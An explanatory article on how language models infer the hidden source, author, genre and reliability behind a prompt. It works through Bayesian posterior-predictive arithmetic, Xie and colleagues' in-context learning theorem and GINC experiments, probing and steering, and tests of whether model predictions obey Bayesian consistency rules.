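# How language models infer the source, author and genre behind a prompt

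## What a language model predicts, and what is meant by the source of a text

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers make one by training a neural network on a very large collection of books, web pages, code and other documents. Most of these documents don't reliably state who wrote them, for whom, or how carefully. Yet these facts strongly affect which word comes next, so a network that can infer them from the text will predict better.

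### Predicting and generating text

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A large model has a fixed vocabulary of roughly 30,000 to 100,000 tokens, according to *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026). If x₁, …, xₜ are the tokens so far, the model computes P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, with the probabilities adding up to one. In an example from *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), the text so far is "The Earth revolves around the", and a good model gives "sun" a high probability and unrelated words very low ones. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next in real documents.

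The prompt is the text that someone gives the model to continue. Software generates a reply by picking one token using the model's probabilities, adding it to the end of the text, and running the model again on the longer text. Lecture slides from Stanford University show that many ordinary tasks can be written as text to continue. For instance, to find out whether "I like Jackie Chan" is a positive remark, one can give the model the prompt "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is" and check whether "positive" or "negative" gets the higher probability.

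Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different text on different runs. The University of Washington course slides *Large Language Models* compare the two on the opening "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding yields "the capital of France", whereas unrestricted sampling can produce "accordion Tuesday gravel", because the small probabilities of many thousands of unlikely tokens add up. The software divides each token's score by a setting called temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. A low temperature favours the most probable tokens, and a high one makes the probabilities more even.

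Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, call a network that has had only this predictive training a base model. A base model continues documents and has no particular tendency to follow instructions. The essay *llms roleplay characters* points out that a base model given a request for a piece of work may add more requirements, because the document could plausibly continue that way. Developers can still get help from a base model by writing the prompt as a transcript. Marks and colleagues mention a 2021 prompt that opened with fourteen conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully, which made another helpful answer the natural continuation.

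Post-training makes this dependable. Developers give the model dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust the weights until the assistant's replies are closer to what they want. Marks and colleagues describe this as refining one of the many characters that the base model can write. The chatbots that most people know have all gone through post-training. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), complains that public debate treats next-token prediction as the whole process of making these systems when it is one stage.

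### The source of a text

In a zoology textbook, the opening "Cats sleep most of the day because" might continue with "they hunt in short bursts and save energy in between". Someone on a pet owners' forum might write "they're bored, or at least mine is, she perks up when we have guests". A parody of a science column might continue with "governing a household is exhausting work". All three are good English and fit the opening. Which one comes next depends on where the sentence appears, and the text before it usually makes that clear.

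A model can predict the next word better if it can tell what kind of document it is reading. Suppose three kinds of document are equally common and each has a different most likely next word. In each kind, that word has a probability of 0.7, and the other two kinds' most likely words have 0.1 each. (The remaining 0.1 goes to other words, in the same way for all three.) A model that cannot tell the documents apart can do no better than give each of the three words 0.3, while a model that can tell them apart gives 0.7 to the right one. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next, and the second model's penalty at this word is lower by a little over half a bit on average. Training rewards such reductions wherever they are possible, but knowing the kind of document does not always help. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based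 Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* notes that "Yesterday, the weather was" is likely to precede "nice" or "bad" and unlikely to precede "cat" in any document.

The source of a text is the process that produced it. The most obvious part of that process is the individual author, with their own opinions and habits of phrasing. Much text points only to a demographic group, such as an age range, a sex, a region or an occupation. The essay *llms roleplay characters* guesses at the source of three openings. It attributes a review by someone six weeks into using a moisturiser to a woman with dry skin who reads a skincare forum, a chatty post about the best *Lord of the Rings* film to a Tumblr user who likes fan fiction, and a notice moving Tuesday's board meeting to Thursday to an executive's assistant. None of these guesses comes close to identifying a named person, and they rely on stereotypes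 that can be wrong, since many men also review moisturiser. But a guess that is right more often than chance is still useful to a predictor, because it is penalised according to how often it is wrong and how confident it was.

The board notice gives less information about its writer than about two other parts of the source, the document type (an office memo) and the audience (people who will attend and who received the quarterly figures with the notice). Each part can vary while the others stay the same. For example, one zoologist can write both the textbook and the forum post, and will explain different things in each.

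A text's source also includes its date. Language models are not trained on documents in chronological order, so *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) treats the date of a text as another hidden quantity the model has to estimate. The last part of the source is reliability, meaning how far one can trust what the text asserts. Reliability is only loosely related to document type. Some forum posts are more accurate than some textbooks, and the author of a parody writes falsehoods on purpose, expecting readers to recognize them.

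A document may announce its source in a byline, a letterhead or a web address. Hubinger and colleagues point out that such a label is only an observation, and that somebody may have faked it or attached it to the wrong page. A prompt that begins "From the *New York Times*" is evidence about where the text comes from, but it is weaker evidence than the same words on the newspaper's own site.

"Process" is deliberately broader than "author". Andreas (2022) concedes in a footnote to *Language Models as Agent Models* that training collections include text from automated processes that have no intentions. A server log, for example, has a source but no author. In fiction, a model may also have to represent characters who are not the source of the text. Marks and colleagues had a base model continue a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference for a job that he secretly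 wants too. To continue it well, the model needs some representation of what Linda and David each want and of the story's implied author, who is the only source of the three. All three are personas, meaning characters or types of author that a model can write as.

### Latent variables, probes and steering

Statisticians call a quantity latent if it affects the data but is not directly observed. The source of a text is latent because the text need not state it. For example, a parody need not contain the word "parody". Statisticians often picture a document as being produced in two steps, first by drawing a hidden context at random and then by drawing the words given that context.

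To find out whether a network has inferred a latent variable, researchers look at its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer and position as it reads. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the text from those numbers. The simplest probe is a direction w, and a text with activations h gets the score w·h, which is high if the property is present and low if it is absent. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method to Alain and Bengio, who used it on image-recognition networks. It also reports that probes for whether a statement is true failed on negated statements, which suggests that some had found features that merely accompany truth in the training examples. A probe for "written by a doctor" could likewise succeed just by detecting medical vocabulary.

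Steering tests whether a model's activations affect its output. While the model runs, researchers replace the activations h with h + a‖h‖w, where w is a chosen direction and a sets how much of it is added. They then check whether the text changes as expected. The direction is often the difference between the average activations for two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews.

The direction that best detects a property can differ from the one that best changes it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions in three post-trained models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, at an equal level of disturbance to unrelated text. In all three models, the best probe and the best steering direction differed for both truthfulness and sentiment, and the best steering direction was closer to the plain difference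 of averages. An accurate probe for an author's age would therefore show that the activations contain information about age, but not whether the model's predictions depend on it. Neither probing nor steering establishes what the model would answer if someone asked it the author's age.

### Where the idea came from

Three works from 2022 and 2023 gave the idea its current form. The most concrete is by Andreas, who claimed that language models, while predicting the next word, sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text. Andreas also claimed that these representations influence what the model goes on to write. If a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a good continuation depends on what else a person with that belief would believe, even if the training data contains very few such people.

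Andreas demonstrated both claims on a toy encyclopedia in which each article has a single author of one of three types. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without labeling their authors, and trained a small network on them (an LSTM, an older design than the transformers behind current models). Of the articles the network then wrote, about 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. If the network had mixed the encyclopedia's contents proposition by proposition, nearly every article would have looked O-type.

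A probe on the activations at the fifth token identified the type of author for 98% of new articles, which is probably about the best possible score. If each token is one proposition, and the two sets of beliefs are equal in size and do not overlap, an O-type author will open with five propositions from a single set about one time in sixteen. A perfect reader would guess wrong in those cases and score 98% overall. Andreas also steered the network by setting its starting state to the average state for A-type articles, and it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

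Real text is messier, and the evidence Andreas gathered from it is narrower. The clearest case is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One unit tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, matching the ratings (reduced to good or bad) with 92% accuracy. Forcing that unit to an extreme value made the network write glowing or scathing reviews. Another case is TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. Models gave truthful answers about 38% of the time with a neutral prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and under 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. This fits the idea that the prompt selects a source, but it is weaker evidence than the reviews. Nobody looked inside the model, and the Professor Smith prompt also said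 that the answerer wanted to be truthful, which might have worked as an instruction.

Andreas acknowledged failures, including a GPT-3 sample that no coherent author would write. Its narrator never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, yet her mother always made it for her as a child.

In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus published "Simulators", an essay that reached a similar picture from worries about AI safety. Earlier writers had sorted future AI systems into agents that pursue a goal, genies that follow orders and oracles that answer questions. As Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators* recounts, janus argued that models like GPT are none of these. The essay instead separated the simulator, the trained network, from the characters and situations it writes. On this view, a false answer may be an accurate continuation of a text whose author would have got it wrong. The term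 "simulator" describes what the training task requires, but little of how the network does it. The title of Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the same point about the more familiar label.

The language of inference comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is everything between the world and the training data: what people put on the internet, how a developer collects and filters it, and how software cuts it into tokens. To predict the camera's output, the model needs hidden states that stand for aspects of the world. It treats a prompt as an observation, infers the hidden states most likely to have produced it, and uses them to predict what would come next. The result depends on the information the model already has. If the prompt is that Evan Hubinger has left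 the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, while one that has learned he grew up there might infer that there was an earthquake.

Researchers disagree about how much of the world a language model must represent to predict text. Hubinger and colleagues reject the view that a model simulates only the author, because what people write depends on their surroundings. But they grant that extra detail about the world brings diminishing returns in accuracy, so they expect a model to represent the writer's immediate environment closely and more distant things only coarsely. Their view therefore allows that a model might have a good picture of the kind of person who is writing but represent hardly any of the events behind the text. When their paper appeared online, one reader objected that working backwards to hidden states was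 a very strong claim to make about a neural network. A co-author replied that it was a way of thinking about predictors, and that he did not expect a predictor to literally carry out the procedure.

The theory leaves most questions to experiment. Do models infer the source of a text, and which parts of that source? If they do, how does a network represent this information, and does the network use it when predicting? What does this mean for the person writing a prompt, since every word of the prompt is also evidence about who is supposed to be speaking?

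## How a belief about the source turns a prompt into a prediction

Suppose a reader knows every source that could have produced a text, how common each one is, and how each one writes. Probability theory then determines how that reader should predict what comes next. If x is the prompt, y a possible continuation and s a source, the prediction is

p(y | x) = Σₛ p(y | x, s) · p(s | x)

The factor p(y | x, s) is the probability that source s, having produced x, would continue with y. The factor p(s | x), called the posterior, is the weight of source s once the reader has seen the prompt. The sum over all sources is therefore an average of their predictions, weighted by how plausible each source is, and is called the posterior predictive. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024), which mentions style as one thing s could stand for, labels the two factors "condition on the latent" and "infer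 latent", respectively.

The posterior comes from Bayes' rule:

p(s | x) ∝ p(x | s) · p(s)

Here p(s) is the prior, the weight the reader gives source s before seeing the prompt. For a language model, this is roughly the source's share of the training text. The likelihood, p(x | s), is the probability that the source would produce exactly this prompt. Each source's posterior is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products over all sources so that the posteriors add up to one.

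### A worked example

Suppose there are only two sources, an encyclopedia and a conspiracy forum, and the prompt contains the phrase "what they don't want you to know". The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Encyclopedia | Conspiracy forum |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of the phrase | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Prior × probability | 0.0009 | 0.005 |
| Posterior | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Share of claims that are false | 2% | 60% |

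Before the phrase, the predicted rate of false claims is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 8%. After it, the rate is 0.15 × 2% + 0.85 × 60%, or about 51%. The phrase contains no false claim, and it raises the predicted rate only by making the less reliable source the more likely writer. Neither source makes false claims 51% of the time, and the figure would move towards 2% or 60% as more text arrived.

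The arithmetic is simpler with odds. For two sources a and b, Bayes' rule becomes

log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = log [p(a) / p(b)] + log [p(x | a) / p(x | b)]

With logarithms to base 2, the forum's log odds start at −3.2 bits, the phrase adds 5.6, and they end at about +2.5. The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so the last term splits into a sum with one entry per token, each counting for or against the forum. Another phrase fifty times as likely on the forum would raise the forum's weight to 0.996, whereas a dry footnote five times as likely in the encyclopedia would lower it to 0.53.

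Each token's likelihood is calculated given the tokens before it, so if both sources tend to repeat a phrase once they have used it, the repetition adds almost no evidence. Only the ratio of the two likelihoods enters the sum, so a prompt can look unlike anything in the training data and still be strong evidence about its source. For example, a prompt with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ under one source and 10⁻⁴² under the other is extremely improbable under both, yet it favours the first source by a hundred to one.

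### Why training favours this prediction

Training should bring a language model's predictions close to the formula's, even though nobody programs the model to apply Bayes' rule, because the logarithmic training penalty is lowest on average when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. If every document comes from a source picked at random, the formula gives those true probabilities. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) argues more generally that minimising this penalty over many random generators of data leads to a Bayesian predictor for the training distribution, and that prompting the model conditions that predictor.

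The argument is about the predictions, not how the network computes them. *TabMosaic* (2026) explains that such a model averages over the hidden task without having to infer it explicitly.

The formula alone is also too flexible to be wrong, because it holds trivially if we treat all text as coming from a single, very varied source. The substantive claim is that a model's predictions behave like an average over sources a person would recognise, such as authors and genres, with weights updated by Bayes' rule.

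A real network only approximates the ideal predictor. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separate two kinds of error for a simpler problem, in which the model sees pairs of numbers and predicts the next output. The "Bayes gap" is the distance between the trained model and the best possible predictor, and better training can shrink it. The "posterior variance" is the uncertainty that remains because the prompt is too short to reveal the task, and training cannot remove it. The same split applies to sources. If a model divides its predictions between an encyclopedia and a forum, it may be poorly trained, or the prompt may fit both.

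### Xie and colleagues' theorem

People often prompt a model with a few solved examples of a task followed by an unsolved one, and the model solves it. This is called in-context learning, in which the text of the prompt changes the model's behaviour while the weights stay fixed. In-context learning is puzzling because ordinary documents seldom look like such prompts. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) were the first to explain it as Bayesian inference, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, according to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023).

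Xie and colleagues imagine training documents generated by hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a random process that is in one of several hidden states at each step. It emits a token that depends on its state, then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current one. For each document, they draw a "concept" θ from a prior and keep it throughout. The concept sets the probabilities of moving between states, and it represents the source, or at least the document type. In a Wikipedia biography, for example, a name tends to lead to a nationality and then to an occupation.

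The leading example from Xie and colleagues is a prompt with "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was" on separate lines. Formally, the prompt has n examples of k tokens each. The last token of each example is the answer, and a delimiter such as a line break follows it. The prompt ends with an input that has no answer. All the examples share one concept, θ*, but no example continues the one before it. In a real biography, "German" would lead to "physicist", but here it is followed by "Mahatma Gandhi". The prompt is therefore very improbable even under the right concept. The standard theorem that posteriors settle on the truth (Bernstein–von Mises) usually assumes independent observations or data that follow the model's own distribution, so Xie and colleagues needed a new proof.

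They compare each rival concept with the right one through the average log-likelihood ratio per example,

rₙ(θ) = (1/n) · log [p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*)]

Apart from the priors, the rival's weight relative to the right concept is exp(n · rₙ(θ)). If rₙ settles at a negative number, this factor shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. The difficulty is that the examples are not independent under a hidden Markov model, because the state at the end of one example affects the start of the next. But only certain hidden states can emit the delimiter between examples, so seeing one narrows down the current state considerably. The likelihood of the whole prompt is then approximately the product of the likelihoods of the separate examples, with a bounded error at each join.

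The right concept wins if it is distinguishable, which means that for every rival θ

Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

KLⱼ is the average evidence, in log-likelihood, that the j-th token of an example gives for the right concept over the rival. The two ε terms are upper limits on how much the abrupt start of an example and its delimiter can mislead. In the log-odds formula, each example contributes up to k tokens of good evidence and one awkward join that might favor the rival. Longer examples help satisfy the condition because they add evidence while the limit on how much the join can mislead stays fixed. Adding more examples does not help satisfy it, because each one brings another join.

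Under the theorem, given distinguishability and some regularity assumptions, the model's most probable answer becomes the most probable answer under the right concept as n goes to infinity. Its error rate then reaches the lowest any predictor could achieve. The result applies only to the top-ranked answer in the limit, for a model that has learned the training distribution perfectly, so it does not cover a prompt with three examples.

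A rival that is too similar to rule out also makes similar predictions, so confusing it with the true source adds little error. Under either of two extra assumptions, Xie and colleagues bound this added error by a quantity that falls roughly as 1/k.

Later work removed some of the restrictions. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, allow mixtures of processes other than hidden Markov models, imperfect training and a finite number of examples. They still require the concepts to be sufficiently different and none to have a vanishingly small prior. In their bound, the number of examples needed depends on the right concept's prior only through its logarithm, as one would expect if evidence adds in log-odds. Their guarantee holds even if the answers in the examples are randomly flipped, because the inputs alone can reveal the task. They cite experiments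 in which random answers barely hurt real models. Wakayama and Suzuki likewise find that uncertainty about the type of task disappears exponentially fast with a few examples, leaving only the difficulty of the task itself.

### The GINC experiments

Xie and colleagues also built a small artificial dataset, GINC, to test whether trained networks behave as the theorem predicts. Each hidden state pairs one of ten entities with one of ten properties, and a fixed table assigns a token to each pair. The entity changes less often than the property, much as a biography stays with one person while moving through facts about them. A concept is a set of probabilities for moving from one property to another. Five equally common concepts generated 1,000 documents totaling about 10 million tokens. The prompts had between 0 and 64 examples, each 3 to 10 tokens long.

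Both transformers and LSTMs learned in context, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of length 10, accuracy was 60% for a 4-layer transformer, 81% for a 12-layer one and 85% for a 16-layer one. The LSTM reached 96% with fewer parameters than any of the transformers, perhaps because an LSTM resembles a hidden Markov model. The 12-layer and 16-layer transformers had the same prediction loss on held-out documents, so the theory, which is based only on the training distribution, does not explain why the 16-layer one was more accurate.

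In-context learning failed after each of three changes to the set-up, and these failures are the best evidence that the hidden concept matters. A model trained on a single concept did not improve with more examples, presumably because it had never needed to infer which concept produced the text. A model trained on random transitions also failed, although its training data included every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. A normally trained model failed on prompts from five new concepts. That agrees with *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, where a prompt can in theory make a predictor optimal for a task that the training mixture covers, but other tasks may require changing the weights.

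Xie and colleagues tested ten sets of four examples in all 24 orders and found that accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points within a set. GPT-3's accuracy varies similarly. Even a predictor that did perfect Bayesian inference on these documents would be somewhat sensitive to order, because the order changes which tokens are next to each other where two examples meet and which entity comes just before the question. The experiment does not separate that effect from the network's own mistakes.

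In some settings, accuracy was lower with a few examples in the prompt than with none, then recovered as more were added. This happened with 12 concepts whose transitions were closer to deterministic. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unnatural structure is distracting at first, which fits the ε terms in their condition, but they did not test this directly.

They tested one prediction on GPT-3 itself, using LAMBADA, a passage-completion test. Five long examples gave 70.7% accuracy and five short ones 69.8%, even though the test passages were short. Showing the five short examples twice gave 69.6%, while ten different short examples gave 71.4%. The differences are small but consistent with the theory that longer examples help and repeated examples add no new evidence.

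### Where real text breaks the assumptions

Hidden Markov models have too little memory to describe ordinary prose. In *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, Lin and Tegmark (2016) proved that in a typical hidden Markov model, the information one symbol gives about another falls exponentially with the distance between them. They measured a much slower decline in English and French text, roughly a power law. However, much of the information at long distances seemed to come from markup in their Wikipedia sample and poems in their French sample.

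In *L²M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) measured the information shared by neighbouring blocks of text, because they consider pairs of symbols a misleading guide to long-range structure. In Wikipedia and in books from before 1919, this shared information kept growing as a power law over thousands of tokens. That growth is also a problem for hidden Markov models. *On Hidden Markov Processes with Infinite Excess Entropy* (2012) notes that a model with finitely many hidden states has only finite information shared between past and future. GINC has 100 states under each of five concepts, so the earlier part of a document can share at most log₂ 500 (about 9) bits of information with the later part.

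The fixed list of concepts is harder to repair. Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, object that people build text by recombining operations, such as naming a capital or listing items, in an open-ended number of ways. They also point out that the older theory tacitly assumes that similar text about different things tends to appear together in the same document. Transformers they trained on data closely modelled on GINC could not solve a wider set of in-context tasks. Models trained on documents generated by small random programs, with loops and conditions, solved the simpler tasks almost perfectly and did better than chance on harder ones. In Hahn and Goyal's theory, which is still Bayesian in spirit, an ideal predictor identifies the process behind the prompt, but it chooses among all the processes the grammar can build and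 initially favours those with shorter descriptions.

Real documents also change source partway through. A news article may quote a politician and end with readers' comments, while a GINC document keeps one concept throughout. The mixture formula can handle this if s stands for the whole sequence of writers, but the number of possibilities is then very large. The theorems also assume that every concept gives every token some minimum probability, so that one strange token cannot rule out the correct concept.

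These failures undermine the claim that Xie and colleagues' theorem explains in-context learning in large models. They do much less damage to the mixture formula, which needs neither hidden Markov models nor a short list of sources. The formula's practical weakness is that nobody can write down the sources, priors or likelihoods for real text, so nobody can calculate the correct answer and compare it with the model's.

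### Sources that only the prior can separate

If two sources give the prompt equal probability, the likelihood ratio is one, its logarithm is zero, and the prior odds don't change. For example, a chemistry teacher might open with "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level", and so might a crank who later claims that water has memory. If both are equally likely to write the sentence and teachers are twenty times as common in the training data, the odds remain twenty to one in favor of the teacher. A model trained on a different mix of documents would predict a different continuation from the same prompt, and both predictions could follow correctly from the training data.

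This sort of tie breaks as soon as the next sentence is one the crank would be more likely to write, so someone writing a prompt can break it deliberately by adding such a sentence. Near-ties behave similarly. If the prior odds are nine to one against a source, a phrase three times as likely under that source still leaves the odds at three to one against it.

Other ties are permanent. If two sources give equal probability to every possible text, it is impossible to distinguish them from any prompt or any amount of training data. Statisticians call such sources not identifiable. An honest witness and a liar who never slips up would be an example if they produced the same statements equally often. The difference between them is irrelevant to predicting text, since both would continue in the same way, so training does not push a network to represent it. But it may matter a lot to a person deciding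 whether to believe the witness. A model can therefore predict well without having identified everything about the source that its users care about.

### Why the weights stay the same on average

Further text will usually change the weight of each source. Yet if one averages over all the continuations that the mixture predicts, each according to its probability, the expected weight is the current one:

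Σ_y p(y | x) · p(s | x, y) = Σ_y p(y, s | x) = p(s | x)

The product on the left is the probability that the continuation is y and the source is s. Summing it over every possible y gives the probability of s. The probability of s is therefore a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is always its present value.

In the worked example, the forum has a weight of 0.847 after the suspicious phrase. Suppose the next thing is a claim the reader can recognise as true or false. It is false with probability 0.512, which would raise the forum's weight to 0.994. It is true with probability 0.488, which would lower it to 0.694. The average, 0.512 × 0.994 + 0.488 × 0.694, is 0.847 again.

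The result depends on where the continuation comes from. If the forum really is the source, 60% of the claims are false and the expected weight rises to 0.874, because real text from the forum carries information that the reader lacks. Text that a model samples from its own predictions carries no such information on average, though any single sample can shift the weights a lot. The equality also requires sampling from the unaltered probabilities, so a low temperature breaks it.

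A related result applies directly to predictions, and does not require anyone to know the sources. It needs exchangeable data, meaning a sequence of items whose order carries no information. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, give the example of a drug trial with 100 patients, of whom 50 have reported their results. If Z₁, …, Zₙ are the results so far, a Bayesian predictor must satisfy

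p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

for every k. The predicted chance that patient 51 recovers has to equal the predicted chance for patient 100. It follows that if a model invents results for patients 51 to 99 and then predicts patient 100, its prediction must be the same on average as if it had skipped them. To see why, let s be the unknown process behind the results. Once s is known, the results are independent and all have the same distribution, so both sides equal Σₛ p(z | s) · p(s | Z₁, …, Zₙ), in which k does not appear. Ordinary prose has no such property. The word immediately after "the" has very different probabilities from the word ten places later, even though the weights of the sources still obey their own martingale rule.

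Conversely, a theorem by Bruno de Finetti shows that, under mild conditions, any predictor that treats an unlimited sequence as exchangeable is mathematically equivalent to a Bayesian average over some latent variable, whatever happens inside the predictor. The equality above is a weaker requirement than exchangeability, so satisfying it does not show that a model is Bayesian. Falck and colleagues used it to test real language models because a model that fails it on exchangeable data cannot be exactly Bayesian, and they reported violations.

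## Whether models' predictions follow Bayes' rule

Calling a language model Bayesian can mean at least three things: that a formula built from priors and likelihoods matches the model's predictions, that the predictions are consistent with one another in the ways Bayes' rule requires, or that the network computes a weight for each possible source and uses those weights to predict. One of these claims can be true without the others. A formula can fit well even if the predictions slightly break a consistency rule, and a network could pass every consistency test without computing any weights. Researchers have tested all three claims, mostly on different models and tasks, and the results differ.

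### A formula that fits behaviour

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested a two-source version of the mixture formula on recognisable personas. They used five datasets, each built around one persona, such as a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each dataset has 1,000 questions asking whether a statement is something the model would say. The persona would answer yes to half of them, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. The prompt contains up to 128 of these questions with the persona's answers, followed by a new question. Bigelow and colleagues recorded the probability that the model gave to the persona's answer to the new question.

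They also steered the model towards or away from the persona with a strength m. Their formula combines the two influences:

log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Here c is the persona, c′ is everything else, and N is the number of examples in the prompt. The constant b is the log prior odds, a·m is the shift that steering causes, and the last term is the evidence from the examples. Bigelow and colleagues fitted a, b, γ and α to the data. They assumed that the probability of the persona's answer equals the persona's posterior probability. Plotted against N^(1−α), this probability follows an S-shaped curve that stays low at first, climbs quickly near even odds, and then levels off.

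Under Bayes' rule, independent and equally informative examples each add the same amount to the log odds, so the evidence should grow in proportion to N and α should be zero. A positive α means that later examples count for less than earlier ones. Suppose, for illustration, that b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. The odds then become even after 16 examples, compared with 4 if α were zero. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds would reduce the 16 examples to 4. Bigelow and colleagues based the exponent on earlier findings that a model's prediction loss falls as a power of its context length, rather than deriving it from Bayes' rule. A perfectly Bayesian reader would also gain less evidence from later examples if they overlapped in content with earlier ones, so a positive α alone does not show that the model updates wrongly.

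On held-out data, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the five personas. Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B gave similar results. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take for the persona to become more likely than not, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 across the three models. Steering behaved like a change in the prior only up to a certain strength. Beyond that, the answers drifted to chance however many examples the prompt contained.

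These correlations are weaker evidence of inference than they seem. The held-out data came from the same personas at other steering strengths, most of which lay between strengths used in the fit. The formula describes behaviour averaged over 100 randomly drawn prompts for each setting, and Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that it fits averages better than raw data. Any process that steadily pushed apart a model's scores for "yes" and "no" would also produce an S-curve, because the model converts those scores into probabilities with a function of that shape. All the models had been post-trained, so b reflects more than how common such people are in the training text.

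An S-curve also doesn't show whether a model averages over hypotheses or selects the most probable one. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, gave GPT-3.5 coin flips that followed a simple repeating pattern. When the prompt contained few flips, the model continued with random-looking ones, but past a certain length it abruptly switched to repeating the pattern. They took this abrupt switch as a sign that the model selects a single hypothesis. But averaging can also produce a sharp switch, since the 2025 formula averages over two concepts and still yields an S-curve.

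### Consistency tests

Falck and colleagues tested consistency directly, using the martingale property. This property requires that a model's predictions after generating extra data match, on average, its prediction without that data. They tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. The prompts contained coin flips, numbers drawn from a bell curve, or short descriptions of patients with or without a symptom and a disease. Each model generated many continuations of the same data.

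Falck and colleagues ran two checks on the continuations. The first tested whether the values generated late in a continuation had the same average as those generated first. The second tested whether a generated value was as closely related to one several places later as to the next one. They ran the same procedure on a reference Bayesian model, and a language model failed a check if its result fell outside the reference model's 95% interval.

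When the prompt contained 50 coin flips and the models generated 25 more, most models passed, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more frequent when the models generated 100. On the bell-curve data, every model shown except GPT-3.5 clearly failed after generating 50 numbers, and GPT-3.5 deviated under other settings. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the patient descriptions. A result outside a 95% interval is unlikely to be sampling noise, but the violation may still be too small to matter in practice.

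Falck and colleagues also checked whether the models' uncertainty shrinks as Bayes' rule predicts. When a Bayesian reader sees four times as many flips, the spread of its estimates of the coin's bias should roughly halve. The spread shrank more slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen only a few flips. Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3 came close to the Bayesian rate. The researchers concluded that the hypothesis of Bayesian in-context learning is false.

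That conclusion is right if the hypothesis is that models follow Bayes' rule exactly. It is less clear whether the results also count against the hypothesis that models follow it approximately, because small errors accumulate when a model predicts from its own earlier output. If a model makes an error on 1% of steps, it will make at least one in 22% of 25-step continuations and in 63% of 100-step continuations. Falck and colleagues anticipated this problem, so they kept most continuations short and removed outliers, but they still found violations.

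A more basic objection is that the property Falck and colleagues tested holds only for a reader who treats the order of the items as irrelevant, and a model may not. A list of coin flips in a document may have come from a person making them up, and people who do that avoid long runs. A reader who gave some weight to such a source would expect the next flip to depend on the last few, and could fail the checks while following Bayes' rule perfectly. Falck and colleagues' practical warning still stands, because someone who uses a model to fill in missing patients in a drug trial knows that the patients' order is irrelevant and needs predictions that respect this.

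The argument that training favours Bayesian predictions applies to a model trained only to predict text, so it may not hold after post-training. The larger GPT-3 did better on the coin flips than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest instruction tuning, which only the later two had undergone, as a possible reason.

### What later work has answered

In the most direct reply, *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked a model the same question many times in a row, leaving its earlier answers in the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift lowered accuracy on a test of common sense, from 78% when they asked each question once to 50% when they estimated the model's answer from such a sequence. Putting five independently sampled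 answers in the prompt beforehand removed most of the drift and brought accuracy back to 78%. Fine-tuning the model to make its early predictions match its later ones reduced the drift further.

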